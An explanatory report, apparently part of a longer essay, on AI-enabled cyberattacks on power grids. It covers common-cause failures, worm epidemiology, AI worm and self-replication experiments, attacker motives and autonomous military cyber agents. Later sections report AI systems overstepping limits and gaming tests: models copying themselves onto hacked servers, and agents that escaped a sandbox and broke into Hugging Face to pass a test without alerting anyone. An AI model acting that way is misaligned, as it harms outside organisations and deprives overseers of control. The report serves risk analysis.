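Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared weakness disables several systems. A simple way to model it is to assume that a fraction *β* of each grid's failures come from causes that strike both. If *p* is each grid's yearly chance of failure, then

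$$P_{both} \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

With *p* at 1 percent and *β* at one fifth, the result is about 0.2 percent, or once in 500 years. That is 20 times as often as for independent grids, although each grid is as reliable as before. Because the outages would usually start together, the fair comparison is with the overlapping outages, and joint failures are about 500 times as frequent as those. The first term accounts for nearly all of the risk. Cutting *β* from a fifth to a twentieth would reduce the frequency of joint failures to about once in 1,700 years, but each country would still have as many outages.

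These numbers are illustrations, and nobody knows the real value of *β* for cyberattacks. An attacker can also raise *β* without finding shared equipment, by striking both countries on the same day. AI would help by letting one group prepare attacks in several countries at once. The attack would still have to succeed separately in each country unless the countries shared a weakness.

### Shared grids, controllers and inverters

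The most direct link between countries' grids is a shared synchronous area. On 4 November 2006, a German operator switched off a high-voltage line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. Other lines overloaded, the continental European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households in several countries lost power. Operators restored it within about two hours. An attacker could cause a similar cascade by breaking into systems in only one country. But neighbours in a synchronous area also share reserves and help each other restart, as France did for Spain in 2025. So although the connection makes joint failures more likely, it also makes each country's own failures rarer and shorter.

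Controllers are more vulnerable because a few large manufacturers sell them in most countries, so a flaw in a popular model exists in many grids at once. The attacker still has to reach each device, and a controller behind a well-run firewall is much harder to attack than one with a cellular modem. Widespread habits, such as leaving default passwords unchanged, which helped the hackers in Poland, may be as dangerous as shared hardware.

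Solar inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels into alternating current, are easier to reach because manufacturers or other companies often monitor and update them over the internet. Johns Hopkins APL warns that an attacker who exploited a flaw shared by many small solar and battery systems could halt their output in several US regions at once. Most US states have no mandatory cybersecurity rules for the companies that control many of these systems together.

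Continental Europe keeps about 3,000 MW of fast reserve for a sudden loss of generation. On a sunny day, 600,000 home solar systems producing 5 kW each would match that. The United States has more than five million solar-powered systems, according to Johns Hopkins APL, so one manufacturer or service company could plausibly control enough of them in a large market. Switching them all off would have no effect at night, but at noon it could exhaust the reserve and trigger load shedding, and might start a cascade if the grid were already weak.

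A long outage from inverters alone is less likely. If the attacker only switched them off, operators could restart the grid with conventional plants and keep the solar systems disconnected. If the attacker ruined the inverters' software, technicians might have to visit hundreds of thousands of roofs, and the region would be short of daytime power for months, but most of the grid could run without the solar systems. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* that physical, operational and digital weaknesses make one another worse, and that studying one kind at a time underestimates the damage when they occur together. For inverters, the bad combination would be a sunny day with little conventional generation running and an operator who could no longer see or control the solar plants.

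### Viasat and CrowdStrike

A single cyberattack can affect several countries, as an attack on a satellite network showed in 2022. On 24 February, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network belonging to the US company Viasat. Western governments blamed Russia. The hackers probably aimed to disrupt Ukrainian military communications, but the network also served customers across Europe. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11,000 MW.

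The turbines kept generating in automatic mode. As in Poland almost four years later, the attack cut the connection to the machines but did not stop the electricity supply. Losing remote control of 11,000 MW would matter much more during a restart, when operators need to raise and lower output in small steps. Reconnecting most of the turbines took weeks because technicians had to replace equipment at the sites.

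The other event was an accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers that used its software. About 8.5 million Windows machines crashed at airlines, hospitals, banks and other organisations around the world. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the affected machines could not start normally, and staff spent days repairing many of them by hand.

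The faulty update of July 2024 reached 8.5 million computers because their owners had chosen to trust one supplier. It needed neither AI nor a worm's ability to spread by itself. No attacker could have prepared that many computers one at a time, but one who gained control of such a supplier would avoid most of that work. The July 2024 failure caused no large blackout, though. It mainly hit office computers and servers, and the relays and controllers that keep a grid running don't use that software. A supplier whose updates go directly to grid equipment in several countries would be a more dangerous target, even if it had far fewer customers.

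### Weaknesses in cryptography

Utilities and manufacturers protect such updates with cryptography. A manufacturer adds a digital signature to each update, and the device checks the signature before installing the update. Cryptography also protects many of engineers' remote connections. If an attacker could forge a major manufacturer's signature, devices in many countries might accept a malicious update as genuine.

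An attacker who forged a signature would still have to deliver the update to the devices and write instructions that do the intended damage to each type of equipment.

A weakness in the cryptography would matter little for many older controllers, because they accept commands without any cryptographic check. The hackers who attacked the water systems in July did not need to break any codes. A weakness would be more dangerous for newer equipment whose security depends on signed updates. If it affected those signatures, manufacturers would have to replace them on devices that utilities keep for decades, normally through a signed update.

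## Could a self-spreading AI program cause a cyber pandemic?

An attacker could avoid much of the work of preparing sites one at a time by releasing a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The extreme case is a "cyber pandemic", a self-spreading attack that disables computers across many countries and sectors faster than anyone can clean them. No worm has caused a long blackout, but past worms could attack only in ways their makers had programmed in advance. In 2026, researchers built experimental worms that use an AI model to work out how to attack each computer they find.

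### When a worm grows and when it dies out

A simple model from epidemiology shows when a worm can grow. Suppose that each infected computer attacks *c* others before somebody cleans it, and that a fraction *v* of those are vulnerable. The average number of computers it infects, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number, is

$$R = c\,v$$

If *R* is above 1, each generation of infections is larger than the last. If it is below 1, the worm dies out. These numbers are only illustrative:

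| Computers each infected one attacks | Fraction vulnerable | *R* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | dies out |
| 10 | 60% | 6 | spreads |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.9 | dies out |

At *R* = 6, the fifth generation alone would contain 7,776 computers. In the last row, the owners have divided the same network into closed-off segments, so each infected computer can reach fewer others. This stops the worm even though the machines themselves are no more secure. To stop it by patching alone, the owners would have to fix more than five of every six vulnerable machines.

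A worm with *R* below 1 can still do damage if it starts in many places. Each starting infection leads to 1/(1 − *R*) infections in total, counting itself, or 10 when *R* is 0.9. An attacker who had already broken into 1,000 computers could therefore infect about 10,000 in total.

Speed also matters in this model. If a worm takes a day to infect each new victim, defenders have time to clean machines, which reduces *c*. A worm that takes only seconds can finish spreading before anyone notices.

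### Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya

The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which the company had released a fix six months earlier. The number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes the worm had reached most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable machines on the internet. Early estimates of the cost were about $1 billion, mostly from clogged networks, since Slammer did not damage files. It stopped growing because it ran out of targets and its own traffic jammed the network. Operators then blocked that traffic, and restarting an infected computer removed the worm.

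Slammer spread even though only about one internet address in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable computer (a very small *v* in the model). Each copy tried about 4,000 random addresses a second (a very large *c*), so it found a new victim roughly every 14 seconds.

The WannaCry worm encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of Windows computers in May 2017 and disrupted hospitals across Britain. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate the damage at about $1 billion in their GovAI report, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. The damage could have been much worse, but the worm contained an accidental kill switch. Each copy checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped if it did. A security researcher registered the address about seven hours into the attack, which halted the worm worldwide.

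NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine the following month, cost about $10 billion by the same estimate. It used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry but also stole passwords, so it could infect machines whose owners had fixed the flaw. Its spread was limited because it looked for new targets mostly inside networks it had already entered, not across the whole internet, and disabled each computer within about an hour. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have done around $100 billion of damage. That equals the cost of the blackout in GovAI's other scenario, but the damage would be mainly ruined data and lost business, and the power could stay on throughout.

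### Different software as a barrier

Slammer spread quickly, but it could not infect computers that lacked the vulnerable database software. A worm that carries a fixed set of exploits can infect only machines with the matching flaws, and a single patch for each flaw blocks the exploit on every machine that installs it. Using a mixture of software therefore provides partial protection. This helps power companies too, since an exploit for an office computer normally doesn't work against a substation controller.

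The barrier is weakest for software that almost everyone uses. Halstead and Righetti define an "elite exploit" as one that works against such software, gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without the victim doing anything. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked these exploits in April 2017, and attackers used them in both worms within about two months. Halstead and Righetti conclude that developing the exploit is by far the hardest part of making such a worm.

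AI could weaken this barrier by helping more people develop elite exploits. A worm could also carry an AI that devises a different attack for each machine, so the worm would no longer depend on one flaw.

### A worm that adapts to its targets

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptable worm of this kind in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The model had no further training. The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off copies that other people run.

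The researchers released the worm from one machine into an isolated simulation of a company network. The network had 33 virtual computers running various versions of Linux and Windows, which represented servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. The researchers had deliberately given each computer at least one weakness. Some of these weaknesses were published software flaws, including the one that WannaCry and NotPetya used, and others were mistakes such as default passwords.

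The team ran the experiment fifteen times, each for seven days without human help. On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and launched working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The chains of copying reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most.

Only 44 percent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. The others usually failed because the model had chosen a suitable method but written faulty code. Other copies of the worm made up for this by continuing to attack the machines that earlier attempts had failed to take over.

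Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. With access to the published advisories, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. WannaCry's victims had two months to install a patch before the attack, but many hadn't done so. A worm that can exploit a flaw within days of its announcement would leave defenders much less time.

Conditions heavily favoured the worm: every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, and the network had no antivirus software, active firewalls or intrusion detection. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the machines, and its growth was roughly linear at first rather than exponential. If infections had grown by the same factor each generation, about 20 infections in five generations would imply an *R* of about 1.5. On a network where the worm could exploit only half the machines,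 *R* would fall to about 0.75. These estimates are very rough, because 33 machines are too few to show how the worm would grow with plenty of targets left.

Guan and colleagues showed that a worm can spread through a varied network when the network is full of ordinary mistakes. Their experiment doesn't set an upper limit on what such worms can do, because it left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and a stronger model would probably write better code.

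### Copying the model itself

An AI worm can spread to a device without a GPU and send its queries to a model running on another infected machine. If the worm depends on only a few such machines, defenders can stop it by finding them. It is harder to stop if it also copies the model to new machines. Guan and colleagues tested this copying separately, because all copies of the worm in their main runs used a shared pool of GPUs. The worm set up a new working model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 percent).

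In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could break into a server through a planted flaw, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer questions. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on one GPU, succeeded in 16 of the 48 attempts in which it did not refuse the task. A larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, succeeded in 9 of 47.

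The researchers also tested commercial models, which cannot copy themselves because only their developers hold the files. These models had to install Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier.

In another demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It received one instruction at the start, found a different kind of flaw at each of the three steps and finished in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The final copy was ready to continue when the researchers ended the test.

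Such a chain would become an epidemic only if each copy produced more than one new copy on average, meaning *R* exceeded 1. At a success rate of 33 percent, each copy would have to attack more than three suitable servers. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 6 percent of attempts at the third step of a separate chain, so at that rate it would need to attack about 17. A suitable server must have a powerful enough GPU, room for the model and a flaw the agent can exploit. Each test server had one simple flaw and no defences, and the agents knew where to find the servers. Air and colleagues expect that finding suitable servers on the real internet would be the main bottleneck.

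Copying the model between machines may also expose the worm. Qwen3.5-122B's files total about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites security experts who think that moving files this large across a monitored company network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI. Those organisations also have the most GPUs. The experts' point is strongest for a utility, where such transfers are probably less common.

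Smaller models could make both problems easier for an attacker. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report research at Anthropic on cheap household devices such as television boxes. A small model got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of this size can already do many of the separate steps of replication but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model, could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect smaller models to match it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the past rate.

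Those tests used simulated devices that were easy to enter through an unprotected debugging connection (Arntz, 2026, *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*). No model in the experiments was both capable enough to replicate and small enough to run on the household hardware. However, Anthropic's researchers got 15 real television boxes to run a model together.

All of these programs are slow compared with Slammer:

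| Program | Pace |
|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | doubled every 8.5 seconds at first |
| Chain of copies by Air and colleagues | one new copy about every 54 minutes |
| Worm by Guan and colleagues | about 5 days to reach half of 33 machines |
| Household-device worm, projected by Zhou and Freeman | would double in days |

A worm needs about 16 doublings to spread from one computer to 75,000. At one doubling every two days, that takes about a month, which should be long enough for defenders to respond if they notice the worm early. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, twice as long as Guan's worm took to infect half its network. A worm could therefore infect much of one company's network before the company reacted, while other companies would still have time to prepare.

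### A fast worm that AI helped to write

The fastest way to cause a cyber pandemic may be a conventional worm built with AI's help. An attacker could use AI to develop an elite exploit, then release it in a small program that doesn't run an AI model. The worm could spread as quickly as WannaCry did because it would not need GPUs or large file transfers.

Halstead and Righetti surveyed about 20 cybersecurity experts and forecasters about a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. By default, the respondents assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards. Their median probability that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high in this scenario as in one where AI stopped improving.

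The survey ended in January 2026. The median expert thought AI would reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic released later that year with restrictions. The sample was small and the question was about damage to data, so the answers are not a forecast of blackouts.

### How much of the world could malware reach?

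In a 2025 survey, the reinsurer Munich Re and CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, asked 93 security experts about extreme outbreaks of malicious software. According to their report, *Key insights into systemic cyber risk*, most respondents thought a severe event could infect a quarter of all systems worldwide. They thought only 15 percent might be fully compromised in that case. They did not expect any event to fully compromise more than half of the world's systems.

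ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* describes the responses more cautiously. The experts thought it would be shocking but possible for malware to infect a quarter of the world's computers, and surprising but more likely for it to infect 10 percent. They expected an outbreak of that size to infect 5 percent of computers within a week, and thought reaching 5 percent in 12 hours would be extreme but not impossible.

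Even 5 percent would far exceed recent incidents. WannaCry infected a few hundred thousand of well over a billion computers, or about 0.03 percent, so a 5 percent outbreak would be more than a hundred times as large. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed less than 1 percent of Windows computers. The survey is useful as a collection of informed judgements about the worst case, but the experts had no comparable event to check those judgements against, and they came disproportionately from American organisations and large companies.

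They judged that patching, dividing networks and keeping backups could reduce an organisation's chance of being affected by 50 to 80 percent. If that reduced *R* by the same proportion, a worm with an *R* of 1.5 would die out. One with an *R* of 6 would still spread, because its *R* would fall only to between 1.2 and 3.

### Where the comparison with disease fails

People who recover from an infection often have some immunity, but a computer restored from a backup is as vulnerable as before. The worm can infect it again unless technicians also fix the weakness. Even if they do, an adaptable worm may find another weakness. *R* can therefore stay above 1 even while defenders clean machines quickly.

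Malicious text can spread between AI agents by manipulating them through the messages and files they read. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) got such text to pass between three agent systems. *AgentWorm* (2026) models a population in which each infected agent contacts five others per round and 40 percent of the attacks succeed, so *R* is 2. If defenders clean 5 percent of infected agents per round without making them immune, the share infected at any time settles at about 95 percent.

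Machines can also differ greatly from the average in how many others they infect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured reproduction numbers of 1.3 to 2.1 among simulated AI agents, but one agent infected 19 others while many infected none. A server that manages thousands of a company's computers could similarly spread a worm to many of them, and a supplier that updates many companies' systems could spread it further. Protecting a few such machines may do more to stop a worm than patching many ordinary ones.

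Other differences from a biological pandemic favour the defenders. They can disconnect a network in minutes, and a patch can reach millions of machines in a day. In the case of the WannaCry worm, registering a single web address abruptly halted its spread.

The number of infections is also a poor guide to the danger for a grid, although the word "pandemic" suggests that harm rises with it. A worm could infect 100 million office computers without causing a blackout, while a much smaller infection in the right control rooms might cause one.

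### From infected offices to a dark grid

Grids can run for some time without their owners' office computers. NotPetya infected the offices of several Ukrainian power companies in 2017, and the electricity stayed on. A worm would have to cross from the office network into the OT network to open breakers or stop generators. The usual separation between these networks reduces *c* at the boundary to almost nothing.

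That separation can fail. In January 2003, Slammer entered the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. Operators lost a safety display for almost five hours, but this was not dangerous because the reactor was already shut down and they had an older backup for the display.

An AI worm would face another difficulty inside OT. Controllers and substation computers rarely have a GPU that can run a capable model, so a copy of the worm there would have to keep querying a model on an infected machine elsewhere. If operators cut the connection to the office network, the copy could follow only the instructions it already had. It could still erase a computer, but it could no longer adapt to unfamiliar equipment. Models that run on cheap devices would weaken this protection.

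The damage would also depend on timing. Suppose a worm reached the controls of 365 US power stations, 5 percent of the total, and they supplied 5 percent of the country's electricity. If they stopped one after another over several days, operators could start other stations and, at worst, ration power. If they all stopped in the same second, the grid's frequency would fall by almost 0.4 Hz a second, under the same assumptions as the earlier frequency example. Without help from reserves, automatic load shedding would begin about two seconds later. This might contain the shortage, but a grid that was already weak could begin to suffer cascading failures.

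To make the failures simultaneous, the attacker would have to program every copy of the worm to wait until a set time. The risk of discovery at each site would be the same as in an attack prepared by hand. If that risk were 1 percent per power station, the worm would have only a 2.6 percent chance of going undetected at all 365. A worm that spreads widely by chance is therefore poorly suited to a coordinated attack, although it could still work if the warnings came too late for operators to act.

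Operators might also shut equipment down themselves. In May 2021, criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company had no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls, but it shut the pipeline down as a precaution and kept it closed for about five days. Many filling stations ran out of petrol.

A grid operator has a stronger reason to keep running, because stopping would cause a blackout. It can disconnect its operational technology from its office network and rely more on manual control. Owners of power stations or gas pipelines might be quicker to shut down, and if many did so on the same day, the grid could run short of supply. However, they could coordinate the shutdowns with the grid operator and restart undamaged equipment once they had checked it.

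A cyber pandemic would strain these precautions most if it lasted for weeks. Utilities in many countries would be competing with each other, and with hospitals, banks and governments, for the same outside specialists and replacement computers. As with transformers, this help could be scarce after a global attack even if it is easy to get after a local one.

### Would a blackout starve the worm?

A worm cannot spread between computers that have no power. In a blacked-out region, most office machines would shut down immediately, and telephone and internet connections would start to fail as their backup batteries ran down, leaving the remaining copies fewer computers to attack. Data centres, which house many of the GPUs, usually have diesel generators, so infected machines there could keep running until the fuel ran out.

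The blackout itself would make it harder for the worm to keep the power off. Substation batteries would keep relays running, but relays cannot run a capable AI model. To respond to each restart attempt, the worm would need a working connection to a model in a data centre or outside the region, and the blackout would tend to break that connection. Without it, the worm could still interfere using instructions its makers had written in advance, but it could not adjust them when operators changed their approach.

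A blackout would not remove the worm. Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory, so it disappeared when the power went off, but most malicious software is stored on disk and runs again when the computer restarts. Copies in countries that still had power would keep spreading and could reinfect machines as they came back, unless operators fixed the weaknesses and reinstalled clean software while the rest of the network was still down.

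## Who would attempt such an attack, and could it happen without an order?

Even if an AI system is very good at breaking into substations, a long blackout normally also requires somebody who wants one. The chance that a particular attacker causes one in a given year is the chance that the attacker tries, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. For example, if a state would succeed half the time but try only once in 1,000 years, perfect AI could at most double the risk from that state, while a war that made it willing to try could raise the risk a hundredfold. If a small group would try every year but had a one-in-a-million chance of success, AI that improved its chances to one in 1,000 would increase the risk from that group a thousandfold.

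### Leading states

A government with first-rate hackers gains more from being able to cause a blackout than from causing one. It can hold hidden access to an enemy's grid in reserve as a threat, and in a war it could use that access to slow the enemy's mobilisation. Volt Typhoon's behaviour fits the description given by Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, who told Semafor that hackers have probably already entered the IT networks of infrastructure companies and are waiting "to hold it at risk for a time and place of their choosing".

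In peacetime, the main restraint is the threat of retaliation. General Paul Nakasone, who used to run the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, said in Axios' *The Big One* that the United States would respond to a direct attack, possibly outside cyberspace as well. Attackers also lose their hidden access when they strike, because victims then search for intruders. Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, since it would make no sense to use the best weapons on everything at once.

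These restraints seem to limit the size of attacks on the grid more than they prevent them. If US officials are right about Caracas, the United States cut power to part of the Venezuelan capital for a few minutes, and Venezuela could not respond in kind. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) notes that the public rarely hears about such American operations. CyberScoop reported that neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed that a cyberattack caused the outage.

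In December 2025, hackers attacked energy sites in Poland, a NATO member that was not at war. Dragos' *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* concludes that they deliberately tried to affect working equipment. It adds that the hackers' partner team spent four months scanning industrial devices in the United States that were reachable from the internet. The prospect of a NATO response did not prevent the attack. It may have kept the effect small, but a lack of skill would explain that equally well.

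AI would weaken one of the restraints on governments, the risk of losing access to a grid once they use it for an attack. If AI agents can regain that access in days, a government gives up less by attacking. It could still face missiles or sanctions in retaliation.

### Weaker states

A weaker state has more to gain from such an attack because it has few other ways to hurt a powerful enemy on another continent. It also has more to fear from retaliation, though less so once the enemy is already bombing it. CSIS has described how the conflict with Iran increased the cyber threat to American energy infrastructure, and hackers linked to Iran became the main suspects in the July 2026 attacks on American water utilities and the British power plant. If the suspicion is correct, they were willing to disrupt civilian services in countries with far stronger armed forces. The disruption was local, so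 it doesn't show whether Iran's government would risk causing a national blackout.

Desperation may predict an attack better than weakness does. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Axios that an attack unprecedented in scale is certain to come, and named Russia as a possible culprit because it was "more desperate" than China. An attack could fulfil his forecast and still cause a much smaller blackout than accidents have. A blackout ten times as large as Ukraine's in 2015 would be the largest ever caused by a cyberattack, but only a thirtieth the size of the accidental Iberian blackout.

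AI would give a weaker state some of the skilled labour it lacks, even if the state did not develop the AI itself. The Center for AI Safety cites Taiwanese researchers who found that Chinese state hackers mostly use DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is less capable than the best models but cheap and less likely to refuse. Other governments can download similar models. The Center thinks that AI that can carry out an entire attack on infrastructure could threaten harm comparable to nuclear weapons, and might be easier to acquire.

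### Criminals and groups that want mass harm

Criminals want money, and a long blackout would make it harder to get because victims without power can't easily pay and governments hunt the culprits. The gang behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline collected about $4.4 million in bitcoin, but announced within about a week that it was closing down, and the FBI later recovered most of the bitcoin. AI lets gangs carry out more intrusions with fewer people, so they might disrupt a utility by accident more often, or sell their access to someone with other aims.

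Terrorists and others who want mass harm for its own sake are harder to deter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence for superpowers, but for terrorists it relies on denying them access to dangerous AI. Lack of skill has probably been the main obstacle for such groups so far. Knake's *Cyberattack on the US power grid* says a major attack would take months of planning, significant resources and a team with wide expertise, though it does not rule out terrorists or criminals. CSIS now thinks AI could enable terrorist groups and even individuals to carry out large cyberattacks.

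It is less clear how many of them would choose a blackout. Johansmeyer questions what an attacker would gain. People who want to cut off electricity also have simpler methods. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina left about 45,000 customers without power, some of them for four days. By the same high estimate as for the Ukrainian attacks, that is about 11 million person-hours without power, three times as much as in the largest of those attacks. Such shootings have remained local, which suggests that few people both want a large blackout and have the patience to prepare one, though AI agents could do that preparation for them.

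### GovAI's argument, in peace and in war

GovAI considers a $100 billion blackout a poor trigger for expensive precautions designed specifically around it. It reasons that leading states may already be able to cause one, but outside active conflict the prospect of retaliation or escalation holds them back, so it is unclear how making the attack easier would affect them. AI that enabled low-skilled attackers to cause such a blackout would probably create more serious risks in other domains. GovAI thinks that $10 billion attacks may provide more useful thresholds.

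AI would have a much clearer effect in a war between major powers, because the side that had prepared attacks on more substations could black out more of its enemy. Russia's strikes on Ukraine's grid show that a government at war may be willing to leave civilians without power. Fear of escalation can still protect countries that are not yet fighting, but a government that expects war within days may be tempted to use its hidden access before the other side finds it and makes it worthless.

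GovAI's claim about low-skilled attackers is sound as advice on which AI abilities to watch, because a system that could manage a campaign against a hundred utilities could manage many other harmful projects. The claim is less reassuring about grids, since a worse danger elsewhere does not make a blackout less likely. Hacking happens almost entirely on computers, so an AI agent could in principle do every step, whereas making a biological weapon involves laboratory work. A group without a laboratory might be able to attack a grid before it could make such a weapon.

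Neither part of the argument applies well to weaker states such as Iran. Iran's hackers are not beginners, so AI would not have to improve their abilities as much, and the threat of retaliation deters a country less when it is already under attack. Of the four kinds of attacker, a weaker state at war seems the most likely to attempt a long blackout if AI made one feasible.

### Attackers who expect to get away with it

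Deterrence works only on attackers who think the victim may identify them. If retaliation would harm an attacker 50 times as much as the attack helped, a calculating leader should hold back unless the chance of being identified is below 2 percent. The danger comes from leaders who wrongly believe the chance is that low.

Britain has not formally blamed anyone for the shutdown of one of its power plants, which may encourage attackers. The dispute over which group was responsible in Poland is less encouraging, because both suspected groups have links to Russian intelligence. A week-long blackout would also leave evidence at dozens of sites and draw in the intelligence services of many countries.

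Attackers can try to frame somebody else. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that imitated North Korean code. Within about two weeks, US officials were blaming Russia. Leaders facing a blackout might not wait that long to act.

Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, told Axios he was concerned that AI would both carry out attacks and detect them, and that officials would trust its reports too much. If officials blamed the wrong country and struck its grid in return, two countries could be without power at the same time even if their grids were not connected and shared no weakness.

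### A weapon that escapes its owner

A government might also cause a catastrophe without deciding to attack. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that this could happen through AI agents that would plan and carry out military cyberattacks with no human involvement.

They begin with feasibility, dividing an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the final damage. They find AI tools that can handle every stage except the last with little or no help. In 2025, there was still no reliable planner to direct the other tools. The results on the Zero Energy range suggest that the best models can now do much of this planning in office networks, but not necessarily in the operational technology that controls a grid.

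Dubber and Lazar argue that governments will build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services gives leverage over an enemy. A smaller country without nuclear weapons might want a "cyber dead hand", an automatic system that retaliates if an enemy kills the country's leaders or cuts the country off from the internet. The need for secrecy makes this less useful, because a dead hand deters only enemies who know about it, and they will search their networks for it. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that there was no public evidence of such a fully autonomous agent being in use.

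Some people expect an arms race to push governments into fielding agents before testing them properly. NotPetya gives this some support, since it was a far simpler program and still spread to Russia after its makers released it. But governments also want control over their weapons, and they could get many of the same benefits from agents that wait for a person's approval before doing damage. A dead hand system could not wait for approval, because its purpose is to act when nobody is left to give it.

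An escaped agent could be a lasting danger because software can copy itself. A runaway drone eventually runs out of fuel, but an agent could split its model into pieces across many computers, keep spare copies of each piece, and rebuild whatever defenders removed. Dubber and Lazar admit that slow or unstable connections would hamper such a model, but they regard that as an engineering problem that a well-resourced state could probably solve within a few years.

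They also answer three objections, one of which is that autonomous agents are too fragile to work unsupervised. They reply that an agent has less to interpret than a drone does, because computers label the data they exchange, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt. This is convincing for office computers, but the label on a substation command identifies the device that should receive it and doesn't show which city will lose power.

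Another objection, which also applies to AI worms, is that copying such large files would expose the agent. Dubber and Lazar note that large organisations have failed to detect thefts of hundreds of gigabytes in time. They add that an agent could install its full model only on powerful, idle machines and leave tiny programs elsewhere. That would be harder to detect, but the agent would then depend on a few machines, as some AI worms do.

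They also doubt that an international ban would prevent the danger. Cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a ban would be hard to verify because a government that disclosed the flaws its weapons exploit would make them useless.

Dubber and Lazar make a stronger case that states could lose control of such agents than that an escaped agent would leave a region dark for a week. They describe an agent that stays hidden and acts only from time to time, and their worked example is one that erases voter records eight days before an election. To cause a long blackout, an escaped agent would still have to learn how dozens of grid sites work, make them fail together and obstruct the restart.

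The threat of retaliation might not stop an escaped agent from attacking. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence requires an adversary that can weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, which an uncontrolled AI may not do. Other countries could still punish the government that released it, so governments have a reason to be careful.

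Officials would first have to work out whether a government, a gang or a runaway program was behind the attack, because they would need to respond very differently to each. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which the US research organisation has run four times, people playing senior US officials start by facing a massive cyberattack. The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is.

### Accidents inside a utility

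An AI agent could cause an outage by accident without escaping. Nakasone suggested to Axios that a state that had broken into systems critical to food and water supplies could cause an outage there by losing control of an agent. Some states already have hidden access to power companies, where an agent's mistake could do the same. The former officials and security experts whom Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

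Human hackers have made mistakes of this kind. In 2017, hackers who had broken into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant accidentally shut down the plant twice. Engineers blamed the first shutdown on an equipment fault, but the second led investigators to discover the intrusion.

Most such accidents would be small. If agents were hidden in 50 utilities, and each had a 1 percent chance per year of causing a failure, there would be about one accident every two years. A grid run to the N-1 criterion, meaning it can lose any one major component and keep operating, would usually withstand the failure, and the accident might alert the other 49 utilities.

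A shared trigger would be much more dangerous. Suppose all 50 agents had instructions to strike if they lost contact with their home country. A damaged undersea cable could then set them all off at once, without anyone ordering an attack that day. Their owners might not be able to call them back over the broken connection. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, warns that attackers may not know how to stop their own AI agents even under better conditions.

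In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped an isolated test environment broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test. The breach shows that agents can attack an outside organisation without an order, even when a leading developer is running them. Other agents may not raise the alarm. The Center for AI Safety reports that none of the roughly 1,200 agents in the group alerted a person.

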